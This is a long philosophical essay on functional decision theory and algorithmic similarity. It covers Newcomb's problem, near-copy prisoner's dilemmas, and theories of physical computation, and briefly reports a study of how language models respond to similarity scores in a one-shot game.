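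MacAskill's argument from discontinuity builds on this. He imagines a physical process S, similar to a gene or a brain lesion, that makes people inclined to take one box and also causes money to appear in box B. Functional decision theory recommends taking both boxes, because S is an ordinary common cause. In a second version, S no longer fills the box directly. Instead, another person examines S, sees that it will make the agent take one box, and puts the money in. The theory presumably now recommends one box, because a prediction is involved. MacAskill asks why it should matter so much that the influence of S passes through a person. There are also cases in between, such as one where the person only partly understands what she is doing.

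He then describes a longer sequence in which S itself becomes a little more complicated at each step until it is a full predictor. At some step, a tiny physical change must switch the recommendation from taking two boxes to taking one.

One defender replied to the first version that the person examines the lesion, not the agent's brain. She doesn't work out the agent's decision, so the agent should take both boxes before and after the change. The defender allowed that the case would be different if the person could infer the agent's whole decision procedure from S. This is a good answer to the version with a single changed step, but the longer sequence ends with a process that clearly models the agent.

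A commenter on MacAskill's critique objected that every decision theory has switches of this kind. If one act has an expected value of 0.999 and another has 1, a small change can reverse their order. Similarly, if a coin determines which of two causal structures the agent is in, a slight change to the coin's bias can change which act causal decision theory recommends.

The comparison is only partly fair, because when two expected values cross, the acts are worth almost the same near the crossing, and choosing the wrong one loses almost nothing. In MacAskill's sequence, however, taking both boxes is better by $1,000 just before the switch, and taking one may be better by as much as $999,000 just after it. Uncertainty can smooth out this jump. Suppose the agent assigns probability *q* to S being a perfect model of its decision, and otherwise regards the contents of box B as fixed. Taking one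 box gains $1,000,000 with probability *q* and always gives up $1,000, so it is better if *q* is above 0.001. As S becomes more like a predictor, *q* can rise gradually, and the two acts have equal expected value when it reaches 0.001. But an agent that knew exactly how S worked would still face a jump, unless dependence itself comes in degrees.

The pragmatic version of functional decision theory mentioned earlier accepts the switches and explains them by what the agent can exploit. The agent takes both boxes against a predictor who uses nationality, and usually does the same against a perceptive human, who predicts this correctly. It takes one box against a full simulation. If it becomes clever enough to tell whether it is inside the simulation, it takes one box there and both in reality. The recommendation has switched twice, each time because a different policy earned more. This explanation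 makes the switches less mysterious, but it assumes that the agent knows how each prediction depends on its decision. A simple yes or no on whether the agent's choice settles the prediction also seems too crude for the perceptive human, because her forecast follows the agent's decision to some extent.

### How often must the other process match?

One could replace equivalence with a probability. Suppose the other process matches the agent's choice with probability *p*, whichever way the agent chooses. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box is worth

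> 1,000,000 · *p*

and taking both is worth

> 1,000 · *p* + 1,001,000 · (1 − *p*) = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000 · *p*

One-boxing has the higher expected payoff when *p*, the predictor's accuracy, is above 0.5005. The predictor therefore only needs to be slightly more accurate than a coin flip, which agrees with MacAskill's remark that a Newcomb problem doesn't need a very reliable predictor.

A prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 requires a higher *p*. Cooperating is worth 2*p*, and defecting is worth *p* + 3(1 − *p*), or 3 − 2*p*. Cooperating is better when *p* is above 0.75.

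| Probability of a match | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5005 | $500,500 | $500,500 | 1.001 | 1.999 |
| 0.75 | $750,000 | $251,000 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | $800,000 | $201,000 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 0.99 | $990,000 | $11,000 | 1.98 | 1.02 |
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | 2 | 1 |

The two thresholds differ because the prizes differ, not because the problems are of different kinds. With the payoffs that Yudkowsky and Soares use for the copied prisoner, the threshold for cooperating is also 0.5005.

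On this approach, a copy that fails once in a thousand runs is nearly as good as a perfect one. Soares and Fallenstein found it hard to draw a diagram that included an opponent that does the same as the agent 80 per cent of the time. That opponent is above the threshold, and cooperating with it has an expected payoff of 1.6, compared with 1.4 for defecting. In MacAskill's sequence, *p* can rise smoothly from one half to one, so there is no sudden jump there either.

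The phrase "whichever way the agent chooses" is essential. Let *c* be the chance that the other player cooperates if the agent cooperates, and *d* the chance if the agent defects. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, cooperating has an expected payoff of 2*c* and defecting 1 + 2*d*, so cooperating is better if *c* − *d* is above one half. The agreement rate in past games can be a poor guide to this difference. Suppose the agent and a stranger each independently cooperate in 99 per cent of their games. They make the same choice in about 98 per cent of games, but *c* and *d* are both 0.99, so the agent would average 2.98 by defecting and 1.98 by cooperating.

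### Correlation through a common cause

Even a large difference between *c* and *d* can mislead the agent if it comes from the wrong source. The standard example is the smoking lesion, which has the same structure as the chewing-gum problem. A lesion causes both early death and a tendency to smoke, while smoking itself does no harm.

Suppose that 500 of 1,000 people have the lesion, and that 475 of those 500 smoke. Of the 500 without the lesion, 25 smoke. So 95 per cent of smokers have the lesion, and 95 per cent of those who abstain don't. If being free of the lesion is worth 1,000,000 to each person and smoking is worth 1,000, people who abstain average 950,000 and people who smoke average 51,000. These are the same figures as for taking one box and taking both boxes against a predictor who is right 95 per cent of the time. By the calculation with *p*, everyone should give up smoking. But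 giving up smoking doesn't change whether a person has the lesion, so anyone who does it just loses 1,000.

The two problems differ once people start to act on the calculation. If all 1,000 people abstain, half of them have the lesion, and abstaining is no longer a sign of good health. The 95 per cent figure applied to people who chose for their old reasons. If an argument changes 1,000 people's minds about Newcomb's problem, a predictor who models their reasoning can take the argument into account and still be right.

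Exact copies also resemble each other because of a common cause, the file both came from. But this file determines how they reason, so an argument that persuades one copy to cooperate also persuades the other. A lesion that affects only people's inclinations doesn't make them draw the same conclusion from an argument.

Evidential decision theorists answer the lesion case with the tickle defence. Suppose the lesion makes people smoke by giving them a craving. Someone who notices the craving already has evidence of the lesion. Among people with equally strong cravings, those who smoke and those who abstain have the lesion equally often, so *c* − *d* is zero and there is no reason to abstain. This works if people can observe everything that influences their choice, which is a strong assumption. Someone who can't detect the craving may still be misled into abstaining.

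The philosopher Joe Carlsmith tests for a closer link by imagining many practice rounds of Newcomb's problem, played with Monopoly money before the real game. You can hesitate, spin round with your eyes closed or choose by counting the letters in a sentence, and the forecast is right every time. You begin to feel as if you decide what is in the box. Carlsmith notes that this is a high standard for a predictor to meet. Two near-copies who are only playing around may soon diverge because of small differences in temperament, but both may still cooperate once real money is at stake. He thinks they should cooperate in that case, because what matters is how well they match given the real incentives.

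### The inputs that matter

This suggests requiring exact sameness on fewer inputs. If one compares the two prisoners only on observations they might receive, the bug on observation 8191 no longer matters, and a predictor whose model covers only the boxes counts as equivalent to the agent. The pragmatic version of functional decision theory loosens the requirement further. It lets the agent group outputs, so that every way of taking both boxes counts as the same act, and it allows a mapping between two processes to omit some inputs and outputs. The agent uses a mapping only if it gains by doing so.

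Comparing fewer inputs also makes chance matches more likely. The relaxation therefore addresses one of the two complaints against the criterion, that it is too strict about near-copies, but makes spurious dependence worse.

It is also hard to say in advance which differences are irrelevant. Carlsmith imagines that one copy gets a blue hat and the other a red one. This probably makes no difference to whether they cooperate. But suppose that a light tells one copy that the other has already chosen. The light doesn't affect the payoffs, but some people would react to it by thinking that the other's choice is already made and they might as well defect. The copy who saw no light would have nothing to prompt that thought. Whether an input is relevant therefore depends on how the program responds to it. The agent has some control over this, since ignoring the light keeps it closer to its copy.

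### The person and the decision algorithm

Soares's distinction between a person and the simpler algorithm the person follows is another way to keep exact sameness. The idea looks like this in code:

```
def person(problem):
    if problem == "boxes":
        return simple_rule(problem)
    return everything_else(problem)
```

A predictor that runs only `simple_rule("boxes")` computes a different function from `person`, but it runs exactly the part of `person` that decides Newcomb's problem, so we can count it as an instance of that part. The equivalence criterion holds without exceptions if the agent program is `simple_rule` rather than the whole person.

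Soares compares this to a shared step in two calculations. One person uses a calculator to see whether 7 divides 1331 and bets on the result. Later, someone else checks whether 1331 is prime, which includes testing whether 7 divides it. The step that both calculations contain determined the bet, and it would be odd to say that the longer calculation did. In the same way, Soares sees himself as a longer calculation built around the algorithm he follows.

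Carlsmith was not entirely persuaded. He identifies with his whole self, so if his decision algorithm also ran in a squid-like creature ten light-years away, he would still feel that he was controlling something else at a great distance. Soares answered with the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters each choose between a stag, which they can catch only together, and a hare, which either can catch alone. Suppose he and Carlsmith sit in one room, notice that they are in such a game, do the same short calculation and both choose the stag. The calculation determines both choices, and neither person controls the other. If they instead had to draw a picture that would make a child laugh, with a bonus for drawing the same one, they would probably draw different pictures, because the drawings would depend on all the ways in which the two of them differ.

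Carlsmith also asked whether a person controls the output of their own algorithm. Soares replied that in his own case the algorithm controls him, because it always picks the option with the highest utility and he can't make it take two boxes. He made an exception for people who are still undecided between theories. Their choice depends on their personality and on the arguments they have just heard, so their algorithm is much closer to the whole person. An awkward consequence is that the algorithm of someone who agonises over Newcomb's problem has fewer instances than that of someone who applies a simple rule, even if both end up taking one box.

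Carlsmith suspected that much of the disagreement was about how to use the word "you". That seems right about who does the controlling, but the choice of fragment also affects what the agent should do. Near-copies don't contain a fragment that is too large, and if the fragment is too small, nearly everything contains it. For example, the last step of `simple_rule` might be `return 1`, which the accidental piece of paper also matches. The fragment has to include the reasoning that selects the output, but Soares's distinction doesn't determine how much reasoning that is.

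### Common knowledge as the boundary

Nesov raised a similar difficulty in response to Soares. It is unclear which information is built into a decision algorithm and which it receives as input. Many agents can share an algorithm with very little built in, but it has to choose a policy for a huge range of situations and may never finish. An algorithm with a great deal built in finishes quickly, but few other agents run it. The best amount between these extremes depends on which agents are trying to coordinate.

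Nesov therefore proposed to draw the boundary around the parties' common knowledge of each other, meaning the facts that each party knows, that each knows the others know, and so on. From this common knowledge the parties can build a third program, a decision algorithm that he calls an *adjudicator*, and each party can let it influence its own actions. If it is also common knowledge how far each party will follow the adjudicator, the adjudicator can use that fact too.

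This also works when faults are rare. Suppose it is common knowledge that each of two prisoners follows the adjudicator 99 per cent of the time and otherwise defects, independently of the other. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, each averages 1.99 if the adjudicator recommends cooperation and 1 if it recommends defection, so it recommends cooperation. The prisoners' full programs can differ in other ways, because the adjudicator never compares them.

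Nesov points out that common knowledge of a few facts is much easier to get than common knowledge of two complete algorithms. But the proposal needs each party to defer to the adjudicator, and a selfish prisoner might prefer to defect while the other defers. It works only if their willingness to defer is linked or enforced. It also applies less well to Newcomb's problem than to the prisoner's dilemma, since an agent may know that the predictor is accurate without knowing anything about how it works.

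### Cooperation based on a measured difference

Prisoners could also receive a direct measurement of how much they differ. Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues, in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), study a variant of the program game in which the programs can't read each other's code. Two players each submit a policy, which receives a number measuring how different the two policies are, possibly with noise, and then chooses a move.

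In the main example, each player gets *G* if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets *G* + 1 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player's policy is a threshold, and the player cooperates if the measured difference is no higher than that threshold. The measured difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1. If one player submits ½ and the other submits ¾, the gap is ¼, so the first cooperates with probability ¼ and the second with probability ½.

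If both players submit a threshold of 1, they always cooperate, and for *G* = 3 neither can gain by changing. Suppose one player lowers its threshold by a small amount *t*. The measured difference rises by *t*, so the other player defects with probability *t*. The player who changed defects with probability 2*t*, because its threshold also fell by *t*. Each defection gives the defector 1 and takes *G* from the opponent, so the player who changed gains 2*t* on average from its own defections and loses 3*t* from the other player's. For *G* = 2, which gives the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, the gain and loss are equal, so the equilibrium is only just stable.

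Oesterheld and colleagues prove that with this kind of noise and *G* of at least 2, there are only two types of equilibrium. In the first, both thresholds are at most 0 and both players always defect. In the second, the thresholds are equal, greater than 0 and at most 1. The second type allows partial cooperation. For example, if both thresholds are ½, each player cooperates half the time.

They also prove that, for a suitable difference measure, players can sustain roughly the same outcomes as programs that read each other's code. A measure that takes only the values 0 and 1 is enough. However, the measure used in the proof assigns 0 to one chosen pair of policies and 1 when either policy is paired with anything else. This measure need not track similarity, since the two chosen policies may be quite unlike each other and two copies of the same policy may count as different.

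A further theorem adds restrictions to exclude such measures. Roughly, copies must get the lowest readings, the measure must treat both players alike, and a high reading must give little information about the other player's policy. The game must be symmetric, and each player's move must add a fixed amount to each player's payoff, whatever the other player does. Under these conditions, an equilibrium gives both players the same payoff if no other equilibrium makes one player better off without making the other worse off. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players therefore cooperate with equal probability in such an equilibrium.

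Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether learning could find such equilibria by training pairs of neural networks on a more complicated prisoner's dilemma, in which mutual cooperation gave each player −1 and mutual defection gave each −5. The networks took turns improving their play against each other. In 26 runs from random starting points, they generally ended in mutual defection, with an average payoff of about −5.26. In 28 other runs, each network first learned to do well against copies of itself and against random opponents. Of these runs, 26 ended in partial cooperation, and the average payoff over all 28 was about −2.77. Much of the initial cooperation disappeared during later training. A network that has learned to distinguish copies from random opponents may also fail to recognise a trained opponent that would exploit it.

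Stable cooperation therefore doesn't require exact copies. But as with programs that read each other's code, a causal decision theorist can accept these results, because they concern the people who submit the policies. The theorems don't establish that an agent already running settles a near-copy's move.

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) let *b* be the probability the agent assigns to the other player making the same change of strategy if the agent changes its own. A shared strategy is an equilibrium if no player expects to gain by changing, given *b*. When *b* is 0, this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. When *b* is 1, the players must use whichever shared strategy is best for them. If two players are cooperating in a game with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, one who switches to defection gets 1 with probability *b* and 3 otherwise. On average, this is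 less than the 2 from cooperating if *b* is above one half. Since *b* corresponds to *c* − *d* above, this threshold is equivalent to a matching probability of 0.75.

Kundu and colleagues also prove a limit on how much near-copies can lose. In a two-player equilibrium of this kind, a player's payoff falls short of what the best shared strategy would yield by at most (1 − *b*) times the game's payoff range. With a range of 3 and *b* at 0.99, the loss is at most 0.03. With *n* players, the factor becomes 1 − *b*ⁿ⁻¹, so the guarantee weakens quickly as players join. For values of *b* between 0 and 1, some games have no equilibrium of this kind.

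Nine language models were told that they were playing a one-off prisoner's dilemma and were given a similarity score between 0 and 100 per cent. Six models always defected at 0 per cent, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent, and always cooperated at 100 per cent. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80 per cent, but its cooperation fell back to zero above that.

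Some models treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same move as the agent, but they differed on what it would do otherwise. Cooperation is the better choice above 50 per cent if the other player otherwise defects, but only above 75 per cent if it otherwise does the opposite of the agent. The percentage alone doesn't determine which assumption is right.

The models were also poor at judging whether a score was relevant. Their behaviour barely changed whether Kundu and colleagues said the score came from personality questions, science problems or moral dilemmas. Two models, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, cooperated even when the score supposedly came from random coin tosses or die rolls. Agreement about coin tosses doesn't help predict the other player's move, so these models were treating an irrelevant score as a reason to cooperate.

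### Agents that expect others to resemble them

An agent without a similarity score would have to estimate the similarity from what it knows. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that do this by including themselves in their model of the world. An ordinary Bayesian agent has beliefs about its environment and treats its own policy as separate, whereas an *embedded Bayesian agent* has beliefs about whole universes that contain both, so it predicts its own actions too. Its choice can then be evidence about what similar agents will do. When it faces an identical copy in a prisoner's dilemma, it expects the copy to choose as it does, and cooperates.

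Similarity in this framework is a matter of degree. Meulemans and colleagues measure it by how much information two agents' policies share, or by how well their programs compress together. They prove that an agent that considers simple universes more probable will always expect its own policy to share some information with its environment, because universes with similar agents have shorter descriptions.

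As a rough calculation, suppose a program takes 1,000 bits to write down, and each extra bit halves a universe's prior probability. If the second agent's program were a random string of the same length, it would match the first with probability 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰. But describing a universe with two copies takes only the first program and a short instruction to repeat it. If that instruction takes 10 bits, the chance of a copy is closer to 1 in 1,000.

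This justifies expecting some resemblance before seeing any evidence, but the theorem only shows that the shared information is above zero. A chance of 1 in 1,000 is far too low to justify cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. In Newcomb's problem, where *c* − *d* only has to exceed 0.001, it could be almost enough. The agent would usually need further evidence, such as knowing that both programs came from the same source.

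Meulemans and colleagues also prove that if an agent's prior gives some weight to the true universe, its predictions converge to the truth as it observes more. The agents then approach what the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent chooses what is best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how others' choices vary with its own. But convergence is only guaranteed for predictions about what happens under the policy the agent actually follows. An agent that always defects can come to predict perfectly that its opponent defects too, and still be wrong about how the opponent would have responded to cooperation. Reaching an equilibrium in which the beliefs about similarity are correct requires additional conditions.

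## Is there a fact about which function a physical process computes?

An agent whose beliefs are about whole universes has to find where in each universe its own program runs. But physics describes a universe as particles and fields, and no part of it is labeled `agent()`. The equivalence criterion compares functions, so Yudkowsky and Soares tell an agent to treat its decision as "the output of a fixed mathematical function". Their examples of things an agent might control are calculators and simulations, whose names already suggest what they compute.

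Saying which function a physical process computes requires a mapping between physical states and the function's inputs and outputs. In a pocket calculator, keys close contacts, voltages change and segments of a display light up. To say that the calculator adds, one has to specify which key presses stand for which numbers and which lit segments stand for which results. Given such a mapping, the calculator computes a function if pressing the keys for any input makes the display show the right output. Under a different mapping, the same calculator computes a different function, so the question is whether anything makes one mapping the correct one.

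### A calculator with reversed minus signs

Will MacAskill thinks there is no fact about which function a physical process computes. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, he imagines a foreign calculator that is just like ours, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. For 6288 + 1048, ours shows 7336 and the foreign one shows −7336. If the sign has its usual meaning, the foreign calculator outputs the negative of the sum, which is a different function. If people in that country use the sign to mark positive numbers, the two calculators compute the same function in different notations. MacAskill sees no further fact about which description is right.

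Whether a predictor's full simulation of the agent computes the agent's function also depends on how one reads the simulation's output, so MacAskill concludes that functional decision theory recommends taking one box under one reading and two boxes under another. He thinks requiring only a similar algorithm doesn't help, because similarity depends on the reading too.

It is worth writing this case out as a program. Suppose the predictor's machine shows 2 when the agent would return 1, and 1 when the agent would return 2. The predictor knows this and fills box B when the machine shows 2:

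```
def world5():
    box_b = 1000000 if reversed_agent() == 2 else 0
    box_a = 1000 if agent() == 2 else 0
    return box_a + box_b
```

On a strict reading of the criterion, `reversed_agent()` computes a different function from the agent, so the agent treats its output as fixed and takes both boxes. But box B is full exactly when the agent takes one box. If the agent replaces the call to `reversed_agent()` with 3 − *d*, where *d* is its decision, taking one box yields 1,000,000 and taking both yields 1,000, as in the original problem. The reversal doesn't affect these payoffs because the rest of the world responds to what the machine displays, regardless of how anyone interprets it.

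*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* answers MacAskill by counting two functions as the same if relabelling the inputs and outputs of one gives the other. By this test, the two calculators compute the same function. But relabelling also makes accidental matches much more common, so some relabellings have to be ruled out. Up to relabelling, a piece of paper that reads 2 matches an agent that returns 1. Two random tables that assign one of two moves to each of ten observations have a 1 in 1,024 chance of being identical. If the names of the moves can be swapped, the chance of a match is 1 in 512. If the observations can also be shuffled, only the number assigned to each move matters, and the chance rises to about 29 per cent.

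### Does a wall run a word processor?

In 1988, Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary object implements every finite automaton, a machine that moves between finitely many states by fixed rules. For example, a rock can be mapped onto a machine that alternates between states A and B. The rock's surroundings keep affecting it, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice. We can therefore define "A" as any of the states it is in at seconds 1, 3 and 5, and "B" as any of those at seconds 2, 4 and 6. Under this mapping, the rock goes through A, B, A, B, A, B. A similar mapping exists for any other sequence. John Searle likewise argued that some pattern of moving molecules in the wall behind him would have the same structure as the word processor WordStar.

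MacAskill raises a milder version of this worry. On most accounts of physical computation, a single process can run many algorithms at once. If part of the US economy happened to have the same structure as the agent's algorithm, then to imagine its algorithm giving a different output, the agent would have to imagine a different economy too.

David Chalmers replied to Putnam in 1996 that such a mapping only describes what the rock did. To implement a machine, an object must also behave correctly in cases that didn't occur. For example, the calculator would have shown 4 if someone had typed 2 + 2. Putnam's mapping doesn't show that the rock has this property, because it was built from one stretch of the rock's history and doesn't cover any other. Chalmers conceded that this requirement is still too weak for machines without inputs, since an object that contains a clock and a dial can satisfy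 it for every such machine. He therefore turned to machines whose states have many parts and required each part to correspond to a separate part of the object, a condition that very few objects meet.

How much this helps with the accidental piece of paper depends on the agent. If the agent is a constant program, there are no other inputs to ask about, and a paper that reads 1 implements `return 1` as well as anything does. If the agent is a policy, a paper with a single number fails, because it would show the same number whatever the observation was. A paper with a complete table of moves is a harder case. The paper doesn't react to observations, but someone who looks up a different row reads a different move. If a device that looks up the rows is attached, the paper and device together implement the policy by any reasonable standard, even if the person who wrote the table had never heard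 of the agent.

Requiring the parts to correspond would exclude the table, which has no parts that match the steps of the agent's deliberation. This requirement would also exclude a predictor that reaches the agent's decision by another method, much as it would treat merge sort and insertion sort as different computations.

Chalmers's reply depends on what an object would have done given other *inputs*, so it rules out rocks and walls but not accidental copies. An agent making a choice wants to know what would have been different if its program had given another *output*. An accidental table can match the program on every input even though the table would have stayed the same if the program's output had been different.

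### Two games with buttons

Caspar Oesterheld constructed two games to show how much can depend on what counts as an instance. In One Button Per Agent, discussed earlier, two similar agents each have a button. The first agent's button is worth 1 and the second's is worth −50. You know that agent 1 is an instance of you. If agent 2 also counts as one, you shouldn't press. If it doesn't, a causal decision theorist presses, but an evidential one still refrains because the agents' choices are strongly correlated.

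One Button Per World has the same payoffs, but the agents are in two different possible worlds, only one of which is actual. Pressing the button in world 1 gains 1, and pressing the one in world 2 loses 50. You know that the agent in world 1 is an instance of you. If the agent in world 2 is one too, your existence tells you nothing about which world is actual. With equal odds, pressing is worth

> ½ · 1 + ½ · (−50) = −24.5

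Pressing is worthwhile only if the probability of world 2 is below 1 in 51. If the agent in world 2 isn't an instance of you, world 2 doesn't contain you, so you conclude from your own existence that world 1 is actual and that pressing gains 1 for certain. Causal and evidential decision theory agree whether or not that agent is an instance of you, so the change in recommendation doesn't come from a dispute about control. What counts as an instance of an agent affects what the agent believes as well as what it controls.

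Oesterheld suspects that statements of the form "this physical process implements this algorithm" are not objectively true or false, because there seems to be no way to test them. A commenter objected that whether any agents exist would then not be an objective matter, so there would be no objectively correct decision theory. Oesterheld accepted some relativism and compared decision theories to prior probabilities and axioms, which also have to be taken as starting points.

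### Reasoning as a copy outside the world

Oesterheld's proposal avoids the search for instances. The agent adds to every possible world an imaginary copy of itself that has no physical existence or effects. It then reasons as if it were certain that it is this copy. Oesterheld calls the copy a logical zombie, a term he takes from Benja Fallenstein. He doesn't claim that such copies exist.

The imaginary copy's choice can be evidence about the world, even though the copy can't cause anything. In One Button Per Agent, the agent estimates how likely each physical button is to go down, given that the imaginary copy decides to press. When both agents closely resemble the copy, its decision to press implies that both buttons probably go down, for a loss of 49, so the agent doesn't press. The agent never has to decide whether agent 2 "is" itself. A world that contains nothing correlated with the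 copy doesn't affect the decision, however probable that world is, because its payoff is the same whatever the copy does.

This also removes the problem of the minus signs. The movement of a button is a physical event, and one can estimate its probability without deciding what it stands for. But the correlations have to come from the agent's beliefs about the world, and these include correlations through a common cause, such as the smoking lesion. Oesterheld doesn't think the lesion refutes evidential reasoning, but a defender of the equivalence criterion usually does.

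He lists several other costs:

- The agent never learns anything from the fact that it exists. In One Button Per World it refuses to press even if world 2 very obviously contains no instance of it, so it guards against a world that ordinary reasoning would have ruled out.
- In one sense, the proposal answers the question of where the agent is with a deliberate falsehood, because it locates the agent in a fiction instead of in its real instances.
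- It inherits the five-and-ten problem from evidential decision theory.
- It doesn't work for causal decision theory. The imaginary copy has no physical effects, so a causal reasoner who identified with it would be indifferent between all options.

One could repair the last point by stipulating that the copy's choice "logically causes" the choices of its physical instances. But the agent would then need to know which things are its physical instances, the question the proposal was meant to avoid. Another commenter pointed out that the original form of updateless decision theory already does without the search in a similar way, by treating an act as the fact that a given source code implements a given policy.

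### Would another output make the world look different?

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel take the opposite approach and try to define which computations a world runs. Kosoy explained their theory, *infra-Bayesian physicalism*, to Daniel Filan in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*.

Each hypothesis in this theory is a joint belief about the physical history of the world and the outputs of all programs. The agent may be uncertain about both. For instance, it may not know what a program returns but believe that a certain screen will show the result. To decide whether the world runs a program, one supposes first that the program returns 0, then that it returns 1, and compares what the hypothesis predicts about the physical world in each case. The world runs the program if the predictions are completely different, and there is no reason to think it does if they are the same.

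In intermediate cases, the world runs the program with some probability. Suppose that a lamp is on with probability 0.9 if the program returns 0 and with probability 0.3 if it returns 1. Whichever value it returns, the lamp is on with probability at least 0.3 and off with probability at least 0.1, which together make 0.4. The remaining 0.6 depends on the output, so the world runs the program with probability at least 0.6.

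The agent locates itself the same way, using its own source code as the program. To check whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, the agent supposes first that its program, given a red room as input, would raise the left hand, and then that it would raise the right. If the physical world differs between the two cases, then under that hypothesis the world runs the agent with that input.

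This test varies the output, as a theory of control requires. It treats the two calculators alike, because a different sum would have changed both displays. It also removes the need to choose between "the foreign calculator computes the sum" and "it computes the negative of the sum", since each result determines the other and the world runs both programs. Under a hypothesis where an accidental paper would have read the same whatever the agent returned, the paper doesn't run the agent, however well it matches. A card copied from a simulation does depend on the agent's output, so it is evidence that the world runs the agent's program.

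Those verdicts depend on what the hypothesis implies about the paper, which the theory doesn't derive from the physics alone. Kosoy told Filan that the agent starts with a prior that allows any link between computations and physical events, or none, and favours simpler hypotheses. Observation then narrows them down. This can work well for a screen that displays one result after another. But suppose an agent returns 1 and then sees a paper with 1 written on it. The observation fits both the hypothesis that the paper depended on the agent and the hypothesis that it didn't, so the prior and what the agent knows about the paper's history mostly determine the choice between them. The theory replaces the question of which mapping is right with the question of which hypothesis to believe, which is progress because agents have methods for answering the second question.

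The theory also requires the agent to use a set of probability distributions, instead of a single probability for each output, and to judge each policy by its worst case within the set. With ordinary single probabilities, the test would count nearly every program as running everywhere. The theory likewise treats any result the agent already knows as present in the physics of every world. If a hypothesis takes it as given that 2 + 2 is 4, for example, there is no alternative output to compare. Which programs are running therefore seems to depend on what the agent knows. Kosoy and Appel suggest that the answer may still be objective, because a rational agent that knows what another has learned should agree with it about which facts are present, but they leave this as an open problem.

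Other assumptions are more controversial. An agent of this kind can't prefer that a program not run. A more detailed description of the world might always reveal more programs running in it, so in the worst case an unwanted program runs whatever the agent does. The agent must therefore treat additional running programs as at least harmless, which makes the destruction of the universe the worst possible outcome. Kosoy called this the "weirdest and most controversial" part of the framework. The agent also must value computations instead of physical things, so a simulated tree is worth as much to it as a real one.

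The theory also gives no count of instances, and Kosoy argues that no such count exists. Two servers in different rooms seem to be two copies of an AI. But the servers could be moved side by side, or replaced by a single machine that computes every byte twice to catch errors, and there is no obvious point at which two copies become one.

### Finding the agent in the Game of Life

The Game of Life makes a good test of these ideas because its physics is completely known. The world is a grid of cells. A cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off turns on if exactly three are. People have built working computers in this world, with *gliders*, small patterns that travel diagonally across the grid, as signals. Suppose the starting grid contains two such computers, far apart, and both run the agent program:

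```
def life():
    grid = starting_grid
    repeat 10000000 times:
        grid = next_step(grid)
    return value(grid)
```

The text of this program has two subprograms, `next_step` and `value`, and neither is equivalent to `agent()`. A rule that looks for the agent among the world's subprograms therefore finds nothing, although the world contains two instances of the agent. In the discussion of *Decisions with Non-Logical Counterfactuals*, reavowed didn't claim to have a solution.

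Looking for the agent in regions of the grid instead would still require a mapping, just as a calculator does. Suppose a patch of cells sends out a glider exactly when two gliders come in. The patch computes AND if a glider stands for 1 and a gap for 0, but it computes OR if a glider stands for 0 and a gap for 1. Both readings are simple and correct for every possible input, so Chalmers's requirement doesn't rule out either.

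Less natural mappings make the problem worse. A *block* is a two-by-two square of cells that are on. Each cell has three neighbours that are on, so the block never changes. Someone could read a policy from a block and an empty cell that stays off by looking at the block for every observation on which the agent would make move 1, and at the empty cell for every observation on which it would make move 2. By this method the pair "computes" any policy with two moves, but only because the instructions for where to look contain the entire policy. For 1,000 observations, these instructions can take up to 1,000 bits, while a rule such as "a glider in this lane means move 1" stays the same length however many observations there are.

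This suggests accepting a mapping only if it is much simpler than the function we use it to find. For a complicated policy, this test clearly accepts the real computers and rejects the block. However, the test has no exact cut-off, and it cannot distinguish the computers from the block when the agent simply returns 1.

In this world one can also check directly what would have happened if some cells had been different, by changing them and running the grid forward. Either computer responds to different signals as the agent program would, so both are genuine implementations. But changing the first computer's output just as it emerges doesn't affect the second computer, because the change can't reach it. Editing cells therefore gives the causal decision theorist's answer. To get the answer a defender of the criterion wants, one has to change both outputs together, which requires already knowing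 that both computers are instances of the agent program.

An agent that searches for proofs doesn't need a list of regions. It can look for theorems such as "this cell is on at step 9,000,000 exactly when `agent()` returns 1" and prove them by following the signals through the circuits. If the signals are reversed, the theorem has "off" in place of "on" and is just as useful to the agent, so no arbitrary choice of labels is needed. But if the agent returns 1, any cell in any block is also on exactly when `agent()` returns 1. This match is accidental, like that of the piece of paper, and excluding it still requires something like the earlier rule that a proof of a match must not reveal the output.

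### How much certainty does a decision need?

In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares defend functional decision theory but acknowledge that a full statement of it will need a "non-trivial theory" of algorithmic similarity. They don't think solving the classic problems requires one.

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* agrees about the classic problems but doubts that the full theory is necessary. In its version, the agent starts with the act that causal decision theory recommends. It then looks for mappings between its own decision process and parts of the world, weights each by the probability that it is correct, and departs from the causal recommendation only if a mapping shows a way to do better. A mapping to the US economy or a cloud of dust is not a problem, because nobody has proposed one that an agent could check and use.

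Ordinary methods can check whether two processes compute the same function. Two machines running the same code will give the same output for the same input unless something interferes, such as a hardware fault or a number too large for one of them. If the code is hidden, one can look for an input on which the two processes differ. Randomised trials of a predictor can test whether it tracks people's decisions or only a trait that correlates with them. To accept a mapping from decisions to a gene, one would have to see the gene change with the decision.

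This is a strong reply for most cases that decision theorists discuss. In One Button Per Agent, let *q* be the probability that agent 2 will do whatever agent 1 does, and suppose that otherwise its choice is fixed. Refraining is better than pressing if *q* is above 2 per cent, so an agent can be very unsure how to classify agent 2 and still know what to do.

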